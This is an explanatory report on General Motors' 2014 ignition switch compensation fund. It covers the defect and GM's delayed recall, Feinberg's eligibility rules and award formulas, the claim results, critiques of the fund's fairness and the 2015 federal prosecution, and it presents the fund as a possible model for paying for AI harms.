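# GM's ignition switch compensation fund as a model for paying for AI harms

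## Why did GM pay victims outside the courts?

In 2014 the American carmaker General Motors (GM) set up a fund, the GM Ignition Compensation Claims Resolution Facility, to pay people who had been in crashes caused by a faulty ignition switch, and the families of those who died. GM hired a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, to write the rules and decide the claims, and promised to pay whatever he awarded. The fund took claims from August 2014 to January 2015. By its final report in December 2015, Feinberg had accepted 399 of 4,343 claims, which cost GM about $594.5 million. People could claim without suing, but had to agree not to sue if they took the money. The fund is relevant to AI companies because they could face a similar problem if one flaw in a widely used product hurt many people at once.

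Americans hurt by someone else's conduct usually have to seek compensation through the courts. Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others. In the most familiar kind of tort case, the injured person has to show that the defendant was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. In many states, the maker of a dangerously defective product can owe damages even if it was careful, although the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. No-fault compensation pays for a covered harm without requiring anyone to prove that the payer was to blame. Under workers' compensation, for example, an employee hurt on the job receives a set benefit whether or not the employer was careless, and in return generally cannot sue the employer. A company that pays voluntarily normally asks the recipient to sign a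 release, which is a promise not to sue.

GM's fund combined these ideas. Claimants did not have to prove that GM had behaved badly, but they had to prove that the switch had caused the crash, and they signed a release if they accepted the offer.

### The switch

A small spring-loaded plunger inside the ignition switch of these cars was supposed to keep the key from slipping out of "run" into "accessory" or "off" while the car moved. GM specified that turning the key out of "run" should take at least 15 newton-centimetres of twisting force. The switch in the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related small cars of model years 2003 to 2007 needed less, according to a statement of facts that GM admitted and prosecutors attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The brush of a driver's knee or the weight of a full key ring could turn the key.

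Once the switch slipped, the engine stalled. The driver lost the power assistance for steering and brakes, so both took more force to use. The module that fires the airbags also lost power, so they might not inflate in a collision. The sequence could also begin with a minor mishap. An internal GM slide, which the U.S. House of Representatives published as *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), described cars that ran off the road or struck something small shortly before a bigger impact.

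That is roughly what happened in Wisconsin in October 2006, when a Cobalt carrying three teenagers ran off the road and struck a utility box and some trees. None of its airbags inflated, and only one of the three survived. A state trooper wrote in February 2007 that the ignition switch seemed to have moved to "accessory" before the car hit the trees. GM's legal department had his report seven years before the recall.

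### What GM's staff knew

In March 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people, and his report became the standard account. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), a summary for the Senate, traced the trouble to a single engineer who approved a switch far below specification. Drivers complained of stalling almost as soon as the cars went on sale. GM's engineers knew about the stalls but did not class them as a safety problem. According to CBS News, they reasoned that a driver could still get a stalled car to the side of the road.

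That classification led to much of the harm. Because the engineers thought the problem was only an annoyance, they judged each possible repair by whether it was worth the money, and they rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The people investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags were disabled when the key was in "accessory", although others at GM had known this since 2001.

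In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch quietly replaced it with a stiffer one and kept the old part number. For years afterwards, investigators could not work out why newer Cobalts had a much better crash record than older ones whose switches had the same part number. An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer found the answer in 2013 by taking the switches apart and comparing them, but GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

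GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told staff that Valukas had found incompetence and neglect but no conspiracy, and no employee who had traded safety for cost. GM later admitted to worse conduct in its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. In 2005 a manager kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. From the spring of 2012 some staff knew that the switch could disable airbags, and they kept the matter outside the normal recall process for about 20 months while they prepared their explanations. Valukas also had an interest in the matter, since he and his firm represented GM in that agreement, which was reached in 2015.

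GM announced the first recall, of about 700,000 cars, on 7 February 2014 and expanded it over the following weeks to about 2.6 million. At that stage GM linked 13 deaths to the switch, a figure that depended on treating the fault as an airbag defect. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, disputed that premise in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. It argued that stalling is dangerous in itself and had been the ground for more than 300 safety recalls, and that calling the fault an airbag defect kept down both the number of victims and GM's liability. The prosecutors' account includes a woman who died in Georgia in March 2010 in a Cobalt whose switch had moved to "accessory". The allegation was that the loss of power steering had caused the crash, not that an airbag had failed. Trial lawyers put the toll at close to 60, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty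 ignition switch report released*. In the spring of 2014, nobody knew how many victims a fund would have to pay.

### Whom the victims could sue

Many victims had no solvent company to sue. The General Motors that designed the switch went bankrupt on 1 June 2009 and completed the sale of its business on 10 July to a new company, majority-owned by the US Treasury. *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, sets out the terms. The new GM took the factories and brands "free and clear" of most of the old company's debts, including legal claims. It accepted responsibility for accidents after the sale closed, even in cars the old company had built. People who had crashed before then could claim only against what was left of the old company. By early 2014, that was a trust that had already distributed about 90 percent of its shares in the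 new GM. A 2012 court order allowed the trust to accept late claims only in narrow circumstances.

Whether the new GM could be held liable in court depended more on the date of a crash than on how it happened. A grandmother and her 13-year-old granddaughter died in a 2005 Cobalt in Pennsylvania in April 2009, before the bankruptcy, so their family could not hold the new GM liable. A 25-year-old nursing student died in a 2006 Cobalt in Tennessee the following winter, and the new GM could be held liable for her death. Press coverage often blurred this distinction. Fortune's *Can GM afford compensating victims for its malfunctioning cars?* said GM had no legal duty to pay because the accidents came before the bankruptcy, which was true of only some of them.

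GM's protection from lawsuits over the earlier crashes was also uncertain. Plaintiffs argued that GM had concealed the defect during the bankruptcy and should not benefit from doing so, and the courts later ruled partly in their favor. But in 2014, a family whose crash happened before the bankruptcy sale faced years of legal argument over whether it could sue anyone.

Other families had already settled without knowing the most important fact about their own case, because the public did not learn of the link between the switch and the airbags until the recall. In the clearest example, the Tennessee case, a GM engineer told the company's legal staff that the airbags had failed because the car's power status was "off". That finding exposed GM to punitive damages, the extra sums that juries can award to punish a defendant, and GM settled three months later.

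### The call for a fund

Others called for a fund before GM offered one. On 12 March 2014 the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, asked Barra for a $1 billion trust, according to the group's later letter to Feinberg (Center for Auto Safety (2014)). The trust would have covered victims of safety defects whose claims the bankruptcy had wiped out, or who had run out of time to sue. This was broader than GM's eventual fund, which covered only one switch. Twelve days later Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut urged the Justice Department to make GM set up a fund, as Fox Business reported in *U.S. senator calls on DOJ to force GM compensation fund*. As a state attorney general in 2009, he had tried to keep the liability shield out of the bankruptcy, according to Consumerist's *Senator Asks Justice Department To Hold GM Responsible For Ignition Fire Lawsuits*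 (2014).

On 1 April, with relatives of the dead in the room, Barra told a House committee that GM had hired Feinberg to advise it. She would not promise a fund, as The Truth About Cars noted in *Barra, Friedman Testify Before US House Committee* (2014), and left it to Feinberg to work out what GM should do next.

Feinberg was the obvious choice because he had run the funds for victims of the September 11 attacks, the BP oil spill and the Boston Marathon bombing. Congress created the September 11 fund by law and taxpayers financed it, BP put up its own money after talks with the White House, and donors paid for Boston's. GM's fund is most like BP's, because a company facing claims chose to create it and received releases from those claims in return. GM also limited which vehicles and recalls the fund covered. Feinberg (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that GM had no right to appeal an award,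 but that the administrators had no authority to add other vehicles or recalls.

### GM's reasons

Barra presented the payments as a duty. In *GM CEO Mary Barra's Remarks to Employees on Valukas Report Findings* (2014), she announced the compensation programme and said GM would "do the right thing for those who were harmed". She had earlier spoken to Congress of "civic responsibilities as well as legal responsibilities", according to the Bangkok Post's *GM boss deeply sorry after deadly crashes* (2014). Such statements are weak evidence on their own, but the terms of the fund give them some support. Feinberg could pay for crashes from before July 2009, and could add to old settlements where the fund's formula gave more. GM had a strong argument that it owed those people nothing, and Royal Oakes, a Los Angeles lawyer, warned in Business Insurance that reopening claims settled before the bankruptcy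 could weaken GM's later efforts to hold people to the bankruptcy's terms.

GM's conduct in court is harder to explain by duty alone. In April 2014 it asked the bankruptcy court to stop suits over the lost value of cars, and a spokesman said it had not decided whether to do the same for suits over deaths, as the ABA Journal reported in *GM seeks bankruptcy court ban on class actions alleging lost value*. On 1 August, the day the fund began taking claims, GM asked the court to block suits by people injured before the sale. They could still apply to Feinberg, but if GM won, they would have almost no other way to seek compensation. GM was willing to pay these families as long as it could avoid a jury trial.

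GM's most straightforward commercial reason was to avoid trials, especially over crashes after July 2009. GM had no shield against those claims, and its outside lawyers had warned by 2011 that it might face punitive damages. Every release removed one such case. Larry Walsh, a crisis consultant, told Business Insurance that years of litigation could cost GM more than the fund would. Some 300 people had contacted Jere Beasley, an Alabama plaintiffs' lawyer, about suing. But avoiding trials does not explain why GM also paid for the older crashes, since the shield looked likely to spare it those trials without any payment.

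Reputation and politics better explain why GM paid those claims. Nir Kossovsky, who ran a firm advising companies on their reputations, called the fund one of the best strategic moves GM could have made, and said investors knew Feinberg for keeping compensation under control. GM could also afford it. Fortune quoted an analyst's estimate that even a $5 billion bill would take only about $3 off the value of each share, and GM had $38.3 billion in cash and available credit. Refusing would have meant telling the parents of dead teenagers that GM, which taxpayers had rescued five years earlier, would not pay them because of the date of the crash.

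The timing suggests that GM was also responding to Congress and prosecutors. A criminal investigation was under way before GM hired Feinberg, and the hiring became public on the day of Barra's first congressional hearing. When prosecutors agreed in 2015 to put off charges against GM, they listed the fund among their reasons. The fund therefore helped GM in the negotiation, but no internal company document made public settles whether GM set it up for that purpose.

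The fund's exclusions may be the most telling evidence of why GM paid. The fund covered only death and physical injury, not the lost value of owners' cars. GM used its bankruptcy shield from the start against owners' claims for that loss, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit estimated at $7 billion to $10 billion. One can defend the distinction on moral grounds, since a death is a more serious harm than a lower resale price. But it also meant that GM waived the shield where the bill was smaller and public anger greatest, and relied on it against claims worth more than ten times what the fund would cost.

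## How did the fund decide claims, and what did it pay?

Feinberg published the fund's protocol on 30 June 2014. It set out who could claim, what they had to prove and how he would calculate awards. He had consulted plaintiffs' lawyers, car-safety groups and GM, and he took sole responsibility for the result, although GM had decided which cars were eligible. The protocol's full text is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), the record of a July 2014 hearing at which he defended it.

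GM set no cap on the total it would pay. It paid awards from its revenue, according to Claims Journal's *GM to Pay All Claims From Faulty Ignition Switches* (2014), so there was no separate pool of money that could run out. For claims involving a death or one of the gravest injuries, both GM and the claimant could send Feinberg information and ask to meet him. GM waived any right to appeal an award. Claimants could not appeal either, as Feinberg told USA Today in an interview that The Legal Examiner quoted. Unlike GM, however, a claimant who disliked the offer could refuse it and sue.

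### Which crashes qualified

GM sent more than 5 million notices to current and former owners, and the fund began taking claims on 1 August 2014. Feinberg extended the original deadline of 31 December to 31 January 2015 after GM was criticized over the case of a Connecticut woman who died in a 2003 crash. GM had known for years that her crash was linked to the switch but had not told her family, as the Associated Press reported in CBS News' *Deadline Extended For Compensation Claims Against GM*.

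A claim first had to involve an eligible car. The protocol covered about 1.6 million cars of model years 2003 to 2007 that had left the factory with the bad switch. It also covered about 1 million cars of model years 2008 to 2011, but only if a dealer or garage had fitted the old switch as a replacement part before the crash. Cars in either group were ineligible if they had already had the recall repair. The list of eligible cars was fixed, and it excluded more than 8 million other cars with ignition defects that GM recalled on the day Feinberg published the protocol. Senator Blumenthal told the hearing that GM had acknowledged at least three deaths in those cars.

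The rules were less strict about who could claim than about which cars qualified. Drivers, passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles were all eligible. One family, whose daughter had been sitting in the back seat in the 2006 Wisconsin crash, believed that GM had left her out of its count of 13 deaths because the back seat had no airbag that could fail. Feinberg told the senators that back-seat passengers could certainly claim. Anyone claiming for an injury needed records of a hospital stay or medical treatment within 48 hours of the crash. Insurers could not use the fund to recover money they had paid to victims.

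A crash did not qualify if an airbag had inflated or if the seatbelt pretensioners, electrically controlled devices that tighten the belts in a collision, had fired. An inflated airbag showed that the power was on at impact, so Feinberg concluded that the switch could not have caused the crash.

The rule against paying for crashes in which an airbag inflated could exclude some crashes that the faulty switch had caused. The key could slip, the car could stall and leave the road, and a first impact could then knock the key back into "run" before a second impact set off the airbag. The subcommittee's chair, Claire McCaskill, put this to Feinberg, and Blumenthal said he had spoken to drivers who had stalled, restarted the engine and crashed with working airbags. Feinberg thought such cases extremely rare. He also admitted that the rule was partly meant to deter thousands of weak claims that would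 delay payment to everyone else. He offered to look at any case like those the senators described, although the protocol made no exception for them. Families who did not know whether an airbag had inflated could still apply.

### Proving that the switch was to blame

The defect also had to be the proximate cause of the death or injury, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. A claimant could try to show this with the car itself, data from its "black box" recorder, a police report, photographs, witness statements, insurance files or evidence from an earlier lawsuit. Repair records showing that the car had stalled before could also help. Some of the crashes were more than ten years old, and much of this evidence was gone. When a file was incomplete, the fund's staff wrote to the claimant and tried to help complete it.

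Feinberg told Claims Journal that there were "really two key elements" to eligibility, the right type of car and an airbag that had not inflated. He told the senators that a claimant with a photograph of a front-end collision and no airbag showing was well on the way to an eligible claim. But working airbags also stay shut in many crashes, such as a slow bump or a hit from behind, so these two facts could not settle every case, and Feinberg used his judgment to decide the rest. He did not commission engineering studies of individual crashes, and he wrote in his final report that the fund made no rigorous technical finding on whether the switch had failed in a particular accident. An eligible claim was therefore one with persuasive circumstantial evidence, which is less than many courts would want from an expert witness in a product case.

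Feinberg also ignored several defences GM could have raised in court. The most important was contributory negligence, meaning the injured person's own carelessness, which can reduce or bar damages. A driver who had been drunk, speeding or texting could claim on the same terms as anyone else. The fund disregarded legal time limits and the bankruptcy shield too.

When people had already settled with GM, Feinberg calculated their award under the formula and subtracted what GM had paid. A family that had settled for $1 million and whose award came to $3 million would receive another $2 million. If the earlier settlement was larger than the award, the family would receive nothing more.

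### How Feinberg calculated awards

The protocol sorted claims into deaths, catastrophic injuries (Category One) and other injuries (Category Two). Catastrophic injuries were paralysis of the legs or of all four limbs, double amputation, permanent brain damage requiring continuous care at home, and burns over much of the body.

For a death, the fund paid $1 million for the loss of the person, $300,000 for a surviving spouse and $300,000 for each surviving dependant. These sums were for grief and suffering and did not vary with income. If the person who died left a spouse and two children, they came to $1.9 million:

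$1,000,000 + $300,000 + (2 × $300,000) = $1,900,000

The fund then added the family's lost earnings. In one of Feinberg's examples, the family of a married 25-year-old who earned $75,000 a year and had two children would receive $5.1 million. Lost earnings therefore made up about $3.2 million of the award, or roughly 43 years of salary.

Families could choose how Feinberg estimated lost earnings. Under Track A, they supplied the person's age, pay, job benefits and dependants, and the fund applied national averages. According to the fund's official FAQ, reproduced by The Legal Examiner, the averages covered life expectancy, growth in earnings, taxes and the share of income people spend on themselves. The protocol listed the data but gave no equation, so an outsider cannot reproduce the $3.2 million exactly. For children and others with little or no record of earnings, the fund used the average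 income of all American wage earners in 2013.

Under Track B, the family submitted a full economic analysis and could argue that its circumstances were extraordinary, which took more paperwork and time. Families could also ask to see Feinberg in person. Legal News (2014) reported that two of the Wisconsin families did so in August 2014. Their lawyer said they had told Feinberg that the identities of the badly bruised girls were confused on the night of the crash, which might justify paying more than the standard formula. One of the mothers said afterwards that Feinberg had wanted to get a sense of who their daughters were.

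Income made a large difference. West Hawaii Today gave another of Feinberg's examples, in which the family of a married 25-year-old with three children who earned $46,000 would receive about $4 million. That was about $1.1 million less than the family in the first example would receive, even though the third child added $300,000. The award for an unemployed 17-year-old who lived at home could be $2.2 million.

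Awards for catastrophic injury could be higher than awards for death, because the survivor needed care for life. The fund calculated lost earnings as it did for deaths and, where necessary, added the cost of a long-term care plan, including home help, equipment, medicines and changes to the house. Compensation for suffering rose with the cost of the plan. Feinberg's examples were awards of $6.6 million for a married 40-year-old paraplegic who had earned $70,000 and $7.8 million for a paraplegic child of ten.

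For other injuries, Feinberg did not look at earnings or the details of the injury. He counted nights in hospital:

| Nights in hospital | Award |
|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 |
| 2 to 7 | $70,000 |
| 8 to 15 | $170,000 |
| 16 to 23 | $260,000 |
| 24 to 31 | $385,000 |
| 32 or more | $500,000 |

The nights did not have to be consecutive, and later stays counted if records tied them to the crash. People who had only outpatient treatment could receive up to $20,000, but only in extraordinary circumstances. Feinberg called the scale "rough justice" and said he had borrowed the approach from the funds for victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and the Virginia Tech shooting. The scale saved him from reading thousands of medical files, leaving more time for deaths and catastrophic injuries. It also produced odd results. An eighth night in hospital added $100,000 to the payment, and someone who went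 home early with a lasting disability received no more than someone who stayed as long and recovered fully.

### The offer and the release

Feinberg promised to pay simple claims within 90 days and complex ones within 180. For deaths and catastrophic injuries, the target was 90 days for Track A claims and 180 for Track B. Both periods began only when he considered the file "substantially complete", so a family still looking for a ten-year-old police report had no payment date to count on.

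Claimants did not have to give up anything to apply, an arrangement Feinberg called a "free preview". They could start or continue a lawsuit while he considered the claim, and GM agreed to pause the legal deadline for suing in the meantime. He sent his decision in writing and gave reasons if he refused the claim. If he accepted it, the letter stated the amount and enclosed a release, and the claimant had 90 days to decide whether to accept.

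The release covered GM and every other party that might be responsible for the defect, including Delphi, which had supplied the switch. Claimants who accepted also gave up any chance of punitive damages. "If you want punitive damages, don't come to this fund," Feinberg told Claims Journal. After a death, all the heirs had to sign the release.

### The results

By 7 November 2014 the fund had received about 2,000 claims and accepted 67, according to Fortune (2014), and Feinberg said more than half of those he had reviewed had no documents. The GM Ignition Compensation Claims Resolution Facility's *Detailed Overall Program Statistics* (2015) show 4,312 claims by 13 February 2015, two weeks after the deadline. Feinberg had accepted 143 and rejected 513, and the other 3,656 were incomplete, undocumented or still under review. He had decided nearly all of those by late August.

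Autoblog (2015) reprinted the fund's final report of 10 December 2015, which gives these totals:

| | Claims | Eligible | Share eligible | Offers accepted | Offers refused | Offers pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 473 | 124 | 26% | 124 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic injury | 280 | 18 | 6% | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Other injury | 3,590 | 257 | 7% | 221 | 36 | 0 |
| All | 4,343 | 399 | 9% | 361 | 37 | 1 |

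About 91 percent of claims failed, and claimants accepted about 91 percent of Feinberg's offers, so the two figures are easy to confuse. Press reports also differ in how they count injuries. Care for Crash Victims' *GM Feinberg Ignition Switch Compensation Program Denies 91% of Claims* (2015) lists 17 catastrophic and 258 other injuries because it used figures from August, before the fund moved one claim between the categories. Just Auto gave 237 approved injury claims, but that is the number of injury offers people accepted, and the final report's total is 275.

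Camille Biros, Feinberg's deputy, told The Detroit Bureau that the rejected claimants could not show any connection to the switch. Some claims involved cars outside the recall, and in others the airbags had worked. Applying was free and GM had written to millions of owners, so the fund could expect many weak claims. But some of the rejected claims were probably good ones from people who no longer had the evidence.

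For the same reason, the 124 deaths are not a count of everyone the switch killed, although they are almost ten times the 13 that GM first acknowledged. Some families never applied, and others could not document what had happened. Feinberg may also have accepted some crashes that an engineer would have attributed to another cause.

Every family with an eligible death claim accepted its offer. All but one of the refusals came from people on the hospital scale, which based offers on the number of nights spent in hospital, and 14 percent of the people on that scale refused. They were also the only claimants who could not ask for an individual assessment, and some may have expected a court to award them more for their injuries.

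Feinberg offered a total of $594,535,752, according to the final report, or about $1.49 million per eligible claim. That total includes offers people refused, and GM paid less. By 29 January 2016 it had paid $554 million to 345 people, an average of about $1.6 million, according to General Motors' *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2015 accounts. Another 17 people had accepted offers but had not yet been paid. The refusals cannot have reduced the bill by much, because 36 of the refused offers were on the hospital scale, worth at most $500,000 each or $18 million together, and the only other was for one catastrophic injury.

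Most eligible claimants were on the hospital scale and received far less than $1.49 million, so neither average describes a typical claimant. Even if all 257 people on that scale had received the maximum, their awards would have totaled $128.5 million. At least $466 million must therefore have gone to the 142 claims for death or catastrophic injury, an average of more than $3.2 million each.

Feinberg's decision to disregard driver behaviour affected most of the eligible claims. In 244 of the 399 claims (61 percent), and in 74 percent of those for deaths, the file contained clear evidence of at least one other factor in the accident. Speeding appeared in 151 of the 399, an unworn seatbelt in 124, alcohol or drugs in 68, a driver who fell asleep in 17 and reckless driving in 7. Some claims involved several of these.

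Feinberg argued in the final report that these claimants would have faced serious difficulty in court, and for many drivers that is surely right. But the 61 percent figure overstates how many people had a weak case because of their own behaviour. The figures describe accidents rather than each claimant's conduct, and the report does not separate passengers from drivers. A passenger whose driver was speeding would usually have kept the right to full damages.

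The decision to disregard the bankruptcy is easier to assess. About a third of the eligible claims, 128 in all, came from crashes before the sale of 10 July 2009. Those claimants would have had to overcome GM's bankruptcy shield before a court would hear their case. Feinberg accepted 15 percent of these older claims, against 9 percent of claims from after the sale, even though evidence for the older crashes was harder to find. One possible reason is that people with old crashes applied only if they already had grounds to suspect the car.

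## Was the fund fair, and did it hold GM to account?

Many of the people Feinberg paid would have struggled to win anything in court. Complaints about the fund are mostly about the people it did not pay and the control GM kept by choosing which cars were eligible and hiring the administrator. Feinberg was never asked to judge GM's conduct, so punishing GM was left to prosecutors and private lawsuits.

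### The cars GM left out

By August 2014 GM had recalled more than 10 million other cars because their keys could also turn by accident, which might disable the airbags, but the fund covered none of them. *GM may be ignoring some victims of faulty ignition switches* (Geier, 2014) reports that GM's spokesman, Alan Adler, said the company had tested the other cars, received few complaints and found nothing close to the problem in the Cobalt. Adler also said that three people had died in two crashes in Chevrolet Impalas, and that GM could not rule out the switch as the reason the airbags had failed.

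At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July 2014, Senator Blumenthal asked Feinberg to recommend a wider fund. Feinberg replied that he was not an automotive engineer and that the choice was GM's.

GM may have been right about the engineering. If the other cars were much safer, opening the fund to them would have brought in mostly weak claims. But GM had spent a decade misjudging this kind of fault, and the fund let nobody outside the company check its judgement. GM could have let Feinberg hire an engineer to examine deaths in the other cars without promising to pay for them. Instead, those families had to sue, and if the crash came before July 2009, they also faced GM's bankruptcy shield.

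Lance Cooper, the lawyer whose lawsuit for the Georgia family exposed the defect, made a related but weaker complaint. He estimated that the fund would exclude crashes in more than a million of the cars GM had recalled to replace the switch. He was probably thinking of the 2008 to 2011 models, which left the factory with the stiffer switch and qualified only if a garage had later fitted the old one. GM therefore had a good reason to ask for proof of the replacement.

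### Lost evidence and no appeal

Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety argued that victims could not produce the required records because GM had hidden the defect for so long. Senator Amy Klobuchar raised a similar concern with Feinberg, who said that a court would require far more documentation and that his staff would help people fill gaps in their records. In July 2015, Canadian Underwriter's *General Motors ignition switch deaths total 124 as compensation fund nears completion* (2015) reported that 453 claims still lacked documents, 24 of them for deaths. Biros gave those claimants until the end of the month to provide them.

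Feinberg was right that his standard was easier to meet than a court's, and it was also easier to meet than GM's own. Biros told Fortune that GM had counted deaths "based solely on the engineering", while the fund took a more liberal view. But that does not fully answer Ditlow's criticism, because GM's delay had destroyed much of the evidence and the claimants bore the consequences. Feinberg could have presumed that the switch was to blame whenever an eligible car crashed head-on and its airbags did not deploy, unless GM showed otherwise. He seems to have come close to this in practice, but families could not rely on it. Nobody knows how many genuine victims went unpaid.

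An appeal might have caught some of the mistakes. Feinberg held that anyone who disliked his decision could sue. That was reasonable for people hurt after July 2009, especially since GM had agreed to pause the legal deadline while he considered their claims. But people with claims from earlier crashes could not rely on suing, because GM was asking the bankruptcy court to block their lawsuits. A second review of rejected claims would have cost GM little and given these people their only realistic chance of correcting an error.

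### Who paid Feinberg

Critics doubted that Feinberg could be independent of GM, which was paying him. On the day of the hearing, five consumer groups asked GM to publish its contracts with him. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Letter to GM on Feinberg Contracts* (2014) described the BP fund, where BP had paid Feinberg's firm a flat fee of nearly $1 million a month under a contract that stayed secret for months. Carl Barbier, the judge in the oil-spill litigation, found that Feinberg was BP's agent and that it was misleading for him to call himself neutral or independent.

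Senator Dean Heller asked Feinberg whether his pay from GM depended on the number of claims. Feinberg said it did not. He added that former US attorney general Michael Mukasey had reviewed his arrangements with BP and vouched for his independence. He also said people would ultimately judge him by how quickly and generously he paid.

Feinberg did well on that test. He accepted deaths that GM's engineers had not counted, and he ignored defences that would have saved GM money. Bob Hilliard, a Texas lawyer who represented hundreds of people with ignition-switch claims, was suing GM and had little reason to flatter an administrator it had hired. He told Reuters that he thought Feinberg and his team had been fair.

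The groups were still right to ask for the contracts. An administrator who hopes for more work from large companies could decide every claim honestly and still write rules that suit his client. For instance, the rule against paying when an airbag had inflated saved GM money and saved Feinberg time, and outsiders could not know how much weight he gave to each.

### The scholars' critique

In *The Corporate Settlement Mill*, the law professors Remus and Zimmerman (2015) examined a wider group of schemes in which a company settles large numbers of claims against itself outside court. They accepted that these can be quicker, cheaper and more consistent than lawsuits, and can reach people who cannot afford a lawyer. They objected that the company usually writes the rules, knows far more than the claimants and answers to almost nobody, and that people may sign away valuable rights without realising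 it. Some judges have also refused to allow class actions because the company already had its own refund scheme.

A year earlier, *Corporate Settlement Mills* (Remus and Zimmerman, 2014) had applied the argument to GM. It noted that a court, agency or public official had appointed Feinberg for most of his earlier work, but GM had hired him itself while trying to shut down other lawsuits. Zimmerman disclosed that he had worked with Feinberg on the September 11 fund.

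They were writing before Feinberg published the protocol, and the finished fund was better than the schemes they feared. An outsider made the final decision on each claim under public rules, and claimants knew what they would receive before they gave up any legal rights. But no court or regulator supervised the fund, and no judge reviewed the releases.

Remus and Zimmerman proposed four reforms: a role for claimants in designing the scheme, regulation in advance, stricter ethical rules for the lawyers who design it, and closer review by judges of the rights people waive. Feinberg partly adopted the first by consulting victims' lawyers and safety groups. Closer review by judges would have helped most at GM, because the people with the oldest claims had to decide whether to waive their rights while the courts were still working out what those rights were.

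### What claimants signed away

Senator McCaskill gave the example of an 81-year-old victim from Missouri. The fund's formula would produce a small award because of her age, but her case for punitive damages looked strong. Her family could accept the award within 90 days, or refuse it and risk having the bankruptcy shield block their claim. McCaskill wanted the offers to stay open until the courts had ruled on the shield. Feinberg said waiting would mean years of uncertainty, and that other people would certainly pursue GM for punitive damages.

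His objection was not very convincing, since GM could have left the offers open for those who wanted to wait and paid everyone else immediately. GM would have lost some of the certainty it was paying for, but the families would have chosen with better information.

The courts changed direction after most claimants had chosen between the fund and a lawsuit. In April 2015 the bankruptcy judge, Robert Gerber, found that the old GM had known enough about the defect to owe its customers direct notice of the 2009 sale, but they had received only notices in the press. He still upheld most of the new GM's protection from lawsuits, because he thought the lack of direct notice had made no difference to the customers. He did allow claims about the new GM's own wrongdoing.

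In July 2016 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned the main part of that decision. It held that using the shield against people who had not received proper notice would violate their constitutional right to due process. Victims of ignition-switch crashes before the sale and owners whose cars had lost value could now sue the new GM. By then the fund had been closed for months. Families who had accepted its money for older crashes had given up their right to sue, at a time when they had good reason to think they had no such right.

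Most people who took the fund's money probably still chose well. The appeals court had let the lawsuits proceed, but, as the American Bankruptcy Institute pointed out, it had not decided whether the new GM was liable for what the old company did. Someone who held out would have waited two years for the chance to start a difficult case. But a driver's family with strong evidence and a claim to punitive damages may have lost a lot by accepting the fund's offer.

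The release also ended a claimant's chance to force GM to hand over documents. This matters because a lawsuit had exposed the defect. GM had settled earlier cases without the public learning what was wrong with the cars, and a fund that collected releases before the recall could have kept the defect secret for longer. GM's fund opened after the recall and the Valukas report, so it hid less from the public, but it still left many records private. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Senators call for GM lawyer's firing*, Blumenthal asked GM's top lawyer whether the company would publish the documents it had given Valukas and unseal its old settlements.

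### What the prosecution added

In September 2015 federal prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from its regulator and with wire fraud. They agreed to put off the case for three years and then drop it if GM paid $900 million, admitted to a detailed account of what it had done and accepted an independent monitor of its safety practices.

In the agreement, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the prosecutors gave GM credit for the fund, its internal investigation, its cooperation and its dismissal of wrongdoers. Barra told employees that GM's steps "to do the right thing" had persuaded the prosecutors, Michigan Public (2015) reported. But the lead prosecutor, Preet Bharara, said that good behaviour afterwards did not absolve a company, according to Courthouse News.

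Nobody can say how much the fund reduced GM's penalty. GM paid less than Toyota had in a similar case, according to Claims Journal's *GM to Pay $900M in Criminal Settlement Over Faulty Ignition Switches* (2015), but the companies' conduct and cooperation also differed. Even so, the credit for the fund gives other companies a reason to compensate victims early. It also means a company may recover part of that compensation through a lighter penalty.

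The prosecution produced admissions, which the fund had not. It also helped people who were still suing, because GM promised not to contradict the agreed facts in any lawsuit. But GM's lawyers limited the damage to the company by having the agreement state that the new GM was not accepting responsibility for the old company's conduct, and that nothing in the agreement weakened the bankruptcy shield.

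The $900 million went to the government, not to crash victims, although some buyers of certified used cars could apply for compensation for financial losses, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. General Motors* (2015). Prosecutors charged no individuals, and Bharara said criminal intent would have been hard to prove. In an article that Public Citizen publicised, the law professor Rena Steinzor argued for jailing car executives. Her complaint applies to the fund as well as the prosecution, since only the company paid in both.

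The fund recognized more deaths than the prosecution did. A GM spokesman told Fortune in September 2014 that the company would adopt the fund's total as its own. A year later, Feinberg had accepted 124 deaths, compared with GM's original count of 13, but the Justice Department (2015) said that GM had acknowledged only 15. Feinberg's looser standard may explain the gap. Still, for the families of more than 100 people whom GM had not counted, the fund's decision was the first formal acceptance that the switch was to blame.

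### The lawsuits, and whether GM would have paid without them

Hundreds of injury and death cases were still pending when the fund closed. The federal court in Manhattan planned a series of test trials to help the two sides work out what the other cases were worth. Fortune's *General Motors settles ignition switch cases* (2016) reports that GM settled the last two test cases in September 2016, just before the fourth trial was due to start, and puts the number of injury and death suits at 234. These settlements, like the fund, paid people without a verdict on GM's conduct.

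The lawsuits gave people another route to compensation when Feinberg had rejected their claims or offered too little. They were the only route for owners seeking compensation for the lost value of their cars. They probably also made the fund more generous. Remus and Zimmerman argued that a voluntary scheme has to be attractive enough to draw people away from court, or the company will face the same lawsuits anyway. GM's fund would have had much less reason to offer millions of dollars to a family that could not sue.

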